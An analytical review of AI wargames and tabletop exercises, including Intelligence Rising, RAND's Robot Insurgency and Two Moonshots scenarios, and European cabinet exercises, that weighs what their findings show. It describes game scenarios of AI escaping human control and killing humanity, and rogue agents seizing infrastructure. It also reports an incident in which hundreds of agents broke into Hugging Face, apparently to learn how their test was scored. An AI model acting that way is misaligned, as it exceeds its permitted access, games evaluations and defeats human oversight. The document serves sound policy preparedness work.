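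At the last decision, no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Players in company roles had often told governments in earlier turns how much safety mattered.

Games went better when states coordinated by sharing research, working together on safety or adopting common regulation. Pausing before AGI also often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic. Some players paused early, but nobody would wait at the end. An early pause puts a team at little disadvantage if its rivals pause too, while a team that holds back a finished system may let the next team win. Avin and colleagues had already noticed in the first structured games that teams reached agreements more easily when they started early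 or faced a common threat, such as an unsafe technology nearing completion. Even when everyone kept a treaty, a dice roll usually decided the ending.

### A game in Paris

Gruetzemacher later moderated a game in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described it in September 2025. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Later he pointed out that nobody had spent anything on safety research that turn. He said an AI catastrophe was now only a matter of time, but that the world might stand a chance if the teams found a way to work together.

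The teams kept racing, and in 2027 one of them deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security holes that let it escape human control, and eventually wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

The facilitator was plainly steering the players towards cooperation, and they ignored him, which counts against the suspicion that facilitators talk their players into racing. But he also decided how the chip ban affected the risk of war and how the escaped model behaved, and he had a message to get across. Gruetzemacher told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong. That is a reasonable aim for a lesson, but it may bias his later account of what the games showed.

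### How much the rules decide

TIME objects that the designers built the rules around their own beliefs that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is very likely to be dangerous. If those beliefs are wrong, we can learn little about the real future from the games. The objection is stronger for some of the patterns than for others.

| Pattern | How the rules or the facilitator encourage it | What players did of their own accord |
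|---|---|---|
| Governments react late | Companies keep generating concerns unless governments act first | Worked on familiar problems while companies neared transformative AI |
| Nationalisation is harder in the US | American attempts face extra checks for opposition in Congress or in court | Chinese teams merged their planning without being told to |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will defect | Chose to defect |
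| The side that is behind attacks | Soft, hard and cyber power all count towards winning | Chose force over a settlement |
| Nobody delays deployment | The game usually ends once transformative AI arrives | Turned down an explicit offer to wait |

The finding on nationalisation is nearly circular. The designers believed that American companies and politicians would resist it and wrote that resistance into the game, and American teams then struggled with it. Governments' slowness is also partly a product of the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless states regulated early or invested in foresight. Players could still have done so, but in most games they didn't do enough.

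The refusal to delay is harder to explain away, but the approaching end of the session may have contributed to it. A team that waits in the last turn of a four-hour game gives up its chance to win and has no later turns in which to benefit from its caution. Real leaders would have to live with the consequences of their decision. The designers could test this by keeping the number of turns secret and continuing some games after a team decides to wait.

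The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts, partly for drama and partly because nobody can convincingly play the politics of 2050. They also thought decision-makers should prepare for the possibility of fast change. Avin and colleagues reported telling players about this bias after every game. By 2024, the facilitators found that the accelerated timetable had been surprisingly accurate. The designers also assumed that deployment is a gamble with everyone's survival, but there has been no comparable test of that assumption.

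The technology tree has also held up better than the choice of players. The designers chose large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft as players and treated start-ups as outside shocks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that by 2024 start-ups were producing the best AI systems.

They designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions. They also point out that they are alike in age, gender and academic affiliation, and call for other teams to develop and run their own games.

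### Who was playing

The players' existing concern about AI could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about unsafe AI should be unusually willing to delay it, so their refusal to delay is more informative than a refusal by people who had never considered the danger. But many of them probably already believed that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world, which is a strong reason to race, steal or attack. Sceptical officials might do none of these things and simply regulate AI like any other technology.

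The findings about particular countries are weaker. Players tended to portray China as more predictable than the United States and at least as careful about safety. But most players were American or European, and many felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, so their portrayal mainly reflects how Westerners imagine Beijing. The facilitators also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and agreements, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in Washington. However, the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

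The shortage of serving policymakers matters because the study offers them advice. Brammer, Vora and colleagues report in *Science 2030* that more than 250 people took part in total, including some from governments, but a few officials among many students would not show how a cabinet behaves. In early 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he still hoped to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

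Exercises held at the White House may be a closer comparison, but their details remain classified. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a process in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from several departments met in the Situation Room, tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, and played them against each other to see how a race might go. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

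### Whether the game changes minds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the game can greatly change players' beliefs. They describe players becoming more willing to discuss transformative AI as a real possibility, less confident in their plans, and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. They say these are impressions from during and just after play, and promise a separate study based on surveys and interviews. CSER also mentions surveys before and after the game and promises publications "shortly". No such study seems to have appeared as of December 2026.

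This is a serious gap for a game whose main purpose is educational. Surveys on the day could show whether players had changed their minds. Testing whether the change lasts would require a follow-up some months later, ideally with a comparison group that spent the same four hours on a lecture or a written scenario. Even a lasting change would not show that the new beliefs were right, because players learn about AI from rules written by people who are more worried about it than most observers.

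Other teams have started to use games in similar ways, though none of this work yet provides an independent check. Google DeepMind worked with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages Intelligence Rising, on a game about AI in science. Brammer, Avin and two colleagues wrote the article that describes it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reportedly drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its writers also used their own judgement and comments from more than 100 people. Where the scenario's plot resembles a game of Intelligence Rising, readers therefore cannot tell from the plot alone whether players behaved the same way or the writers expected the same things.

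## Crisis meetings on cyberattacks, AGI and loss of control

RAND's Day After AGI exercises begin with a crisis already under way, and players have two hours to advise the President about it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the crisis develops over hours of play. The method predates the current interest in AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes earlier exercises in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through attacks on information systems during a regional conflict.

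In the standard AGI version, the players act as the Principals Committee, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who called the meeting. Each player represents a department but doesn't have to imitate its head. The group debates options from its fictional staff and recommends a course of action, then does so again after the crisis worsens or takes an unexpected turn. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their earlier advice.

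RAND's notetakers record the key issues on which the players' advice depends, such as who carried out an attack, and the capabilities and playbooks the players want, including needs that the discussion only implies. After several runs of a scenario, analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes and write an after-action report.

### Attribution in Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible until the second turn, set a week later, when the players learn that it was autonomous AI agents. The agents, which do not communicate and whose goals are unknown, have spread through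 digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and the United States would have to act assertively to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They might want a broad international coalition against terrorists, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread.

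Smith and colleagues report that players saw mobilising against China and asking it for close cooperation as mutually exclusive. A wrong guess about who was behind the attack could do serious harm. If the United States confronted China over an attack by a rogue AI, it would antagonise a country whose help it badly needed. If it sought China's help when China had launched the attack, it would lose time and might reveal weaknesses in its defences.

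Waiting for better evidence was also unattractive because the players feared further attacks. Not knowing whether more were coming pushed them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Similarly, in CSIS's experiment, players who didn't know how good their rival's AI was chose stronger strikes.

The players identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Players in all four runs also wanted the government to invest in faster ways to identify who is behind an AI-enabled attack.

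All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis. They saw it mainly as a way to coordinate once both countries knew what they were facing. It could also help earlier, if Chinese officials used it to show that their own systems were under attack. A denial without evidence would probably achieve little, since participants in the US–China dialogue on a faulty weapon expected neither government to believe the other's claim of an accident.

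### Shutting down infected machines

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to disconnect. They also worried about how their emergency measures would affect the economy and asked for estimates, but nobody had them.

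A targeted shutdown would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, including foreign manufacturers of imported robots. Some players wanted a physical off switch in each machine, because a compromised robot might not obey a command sent over a network. In two runs, players raised security and civil rights concerns about putting switches in so many products. The security concern is serious because a way to turn off a country's vehicles and robots would be valuable to the next attacker.

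By the second turn, the players thought much of the country's infrastructure might be beyond recovery, so they asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that any coordinated response would depend on. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics and so could knock out the services the players were trying to save.

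Two groups discussed what the public should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the crisis, arguing that only AI could defend networks against AI.

### How far to trust four runs

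The after-action report describes what "participants" wanted, but the four groups were very different. Officials, current or former, held 17 of the 50 places.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

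Eleven of those 17 places were in the fourth run, where every player was an official, so officials held only 6 of the 39 places in the other three. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually say how many runs raised a point, which reduces this problem, because any point raised in all four runs was also raised by officials. These points include the concern with attribution and the requests for shutdowns, backups and a channel to Beijing. Only one group raised secure communications and two raised messages to the public, so officials may not have raised either.

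RAND also looked for officials who worked in offices that dealt with AI policy, had shown an interest in the subject, or were recommended by its own AI experts. A real Principals Committee would probably include people who had thought much less about rogue AI, and they might take longer to believe in it.

The scenario strongly influenced what the players discussed. RAND's designers listed uncertainty about the culprit among the decisions for the first turn and wrote in a government already considering a shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that attribution and shutdowns dominated the conversation. The players' view that responses to different culprits would interfere with each other is more informative, because it came from their own reasoning about what each response would involve.

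RAND had also chosen the culprit in advance and revealed it in the second turn as a confirmed fact. The players never had to decide what to do if, say, China was 60% likely to be responsible, which may be closer to what a president would hear after a week. Many of them concluded that a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop, but they were responding to a scenario in which the designers had already spread its agents around the world.

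In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on six days at OpenAI and incomplete records, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how a test they were taking was scored. It also found that activity wound down after many of their runs ended. RAND had been right to take seriously the possibility of a cyberattack by many AI agents acting without permission, but it had assumed that the agents would have no known motive and would keep spreading, which is a much harder crisis to manage.

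The analysts had a good deal of freedom in choosing the themes. They used their own observations, and notes that already included needs the players had only implied, to decide which judgements had mattered most. Smith and colleagues describe no check on this, such as having two analysts sort the notes separately and compare the results. Their lists also overlap, with the targeted shutdown appearing as a key issue, a capability and a playbook. The players had no budget, so they could ask for backups, off switches, secure communications and a back channel without giving anything up. The lists are therefore little help in deciding which of these a government should pay for first.

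RAND's answer to most of these objections is that it claims very little. Smith and colleagues offer "an initial view" of the issues policymakers might face and say that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They won't judge which policies are best until they have run a single scenario enough times. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The runs are useful for that purpose. When former deputy secretaries can't think of any existing plan for shutting down dangerous robots, that is fairly good evidence that the government lacks one, whoever wrote the scenario.

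Girven sometimes claims more, writing that the exercises are revealing how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. But players never find out whether their advice would have worked, and the published format includes no measure of a good decision. Smith and colleagues describe a more promising plan for future runs, in which some groups would receive a capability that earlier players had asked for, such as rapid attribution. If similar groups played with and without it, RAND could see whether the capability changed their advice.

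### Two claims about AGI

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Unlike Robot Insurgency, it has no villain or death toll, and its players disagreed more deeply about what the danger was. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

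The players first had to judge whether to believe these claims. A Chinese target of 12 months might reflect inside knowledge or wishful thinking, and a company asking for government help has a reason to exaggerate. This was harder because the players had no agreed definition of AGI. Predd and colleagues found that players' views on how much time the government had to act depended on how they defined AGI.

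Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, and one so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

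The other dispute was about safety. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

Whether the winner of an AI race will dominate and whether the technology could be catastrophic are separate disagreements. A government that believes both is in the most difficult position, because it has a strong reason to race and a strong reason not to. Many players of Intelligence Rising probably believed both, and they deployed the technology when they had to choose.

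Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. The government could check a company's test results, but an assessment of the advantage would be a forecast about a technology with little precedent. Experts might divide over it much as the players did.

Players agreed more on practical matters. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules to remove bottlenecks for American companies, and suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI companies. The scenario opened with a Chinese programme and a deadline, which encouraged this kind of advice. A version that opened with a serious accident at the American company might have led to different recommendations.

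### A pandemic and an economic crisis

Girven also listed Cyber Surprise among the scenarios RAND planned to report on. The after-action reports that followed in 2026 covered much more than cyberattacks. In Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases a virus generated with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who could already make biological weapons or changes the threat altogether. Watching existing experts may be enough if AI only helps them, but if it lets many more people build such weapons, governments have a stronger case for restricting the models, which would also hinder legitimate science and business.

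According to Shenk and colleagues, the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the no-regret options in Robot Insurgency, this would be useful whatever caused the outbreak. Governments would want it for natural pandemics too, so the argument for it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 economic games set outside the Situation Room. They were held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Agreement across 26 games is more impressive than agreement across four, but the players were responding to RAND scenarios about economic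 disruption, and their warnings are opinions. Estimating how fast AGI would displace workers would require evidence about jobs and employers.

### Rehearsals outside RAND's American series

CISA's exercise in June 2024 had a narrower aim than any of RAND's, and it led to a written procedure. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, to practise how their organisations would share information and work together during a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir. CISA called the exercise the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents.

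Scale AI, an AI company, hosted a second exercise later that year, and about 150 specialists took part across the two. CISA used the exercises to refine its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, which explains how companies can report AI incidents and vulnerabilities and what CISA may do with the information. The playbook fills part of the gap that RAND's players kept finding, but sharing is voluntary. CISA does not seem to have published an account of what went wrong in the exercises, so outsiders cannot tell which problems the playbook fixed.

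The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation much closer to Robot Insurgency. On 8 April 2025, at a symposium in Washington, players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. Players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign governments, including China's. RAND's Principals Committee, by contrast, could only discuss what Beijing might do.

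One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and that a plan covering every possible threat seemed impossible to write. This is one attendee's impression, and the institute's short account omits what the teams decided. His second point is still a useful challenge to RAND's players, who responded to most problems by asking for another playbook. CISA's approach may be more practical, since an agreed way to share information can help in an emergency nobody foresaw.

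RAND Europe has since run Day After exercises with the people who would have to use such plans. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their Cabinet. Using officials as players avoids the main weakness in the Robot Insurgency sample, but one session per country is too little to compare the three governments.

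In the scenario, criminals use a fictional advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone can download and run it, so the government can no longer contain the problem by pressuring one company.

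The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They also could not independently judge what FlowGPT could do and had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk. Players in Two Moonshots had a similar difficulty with a company that had an interest in talking up its system. The European officials wanted their governments to build the technical capacity to evaluate models themselves, and Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to press developers for more information. That would give governments more leverage than a voluntary playbook, at least over companies that want public money.
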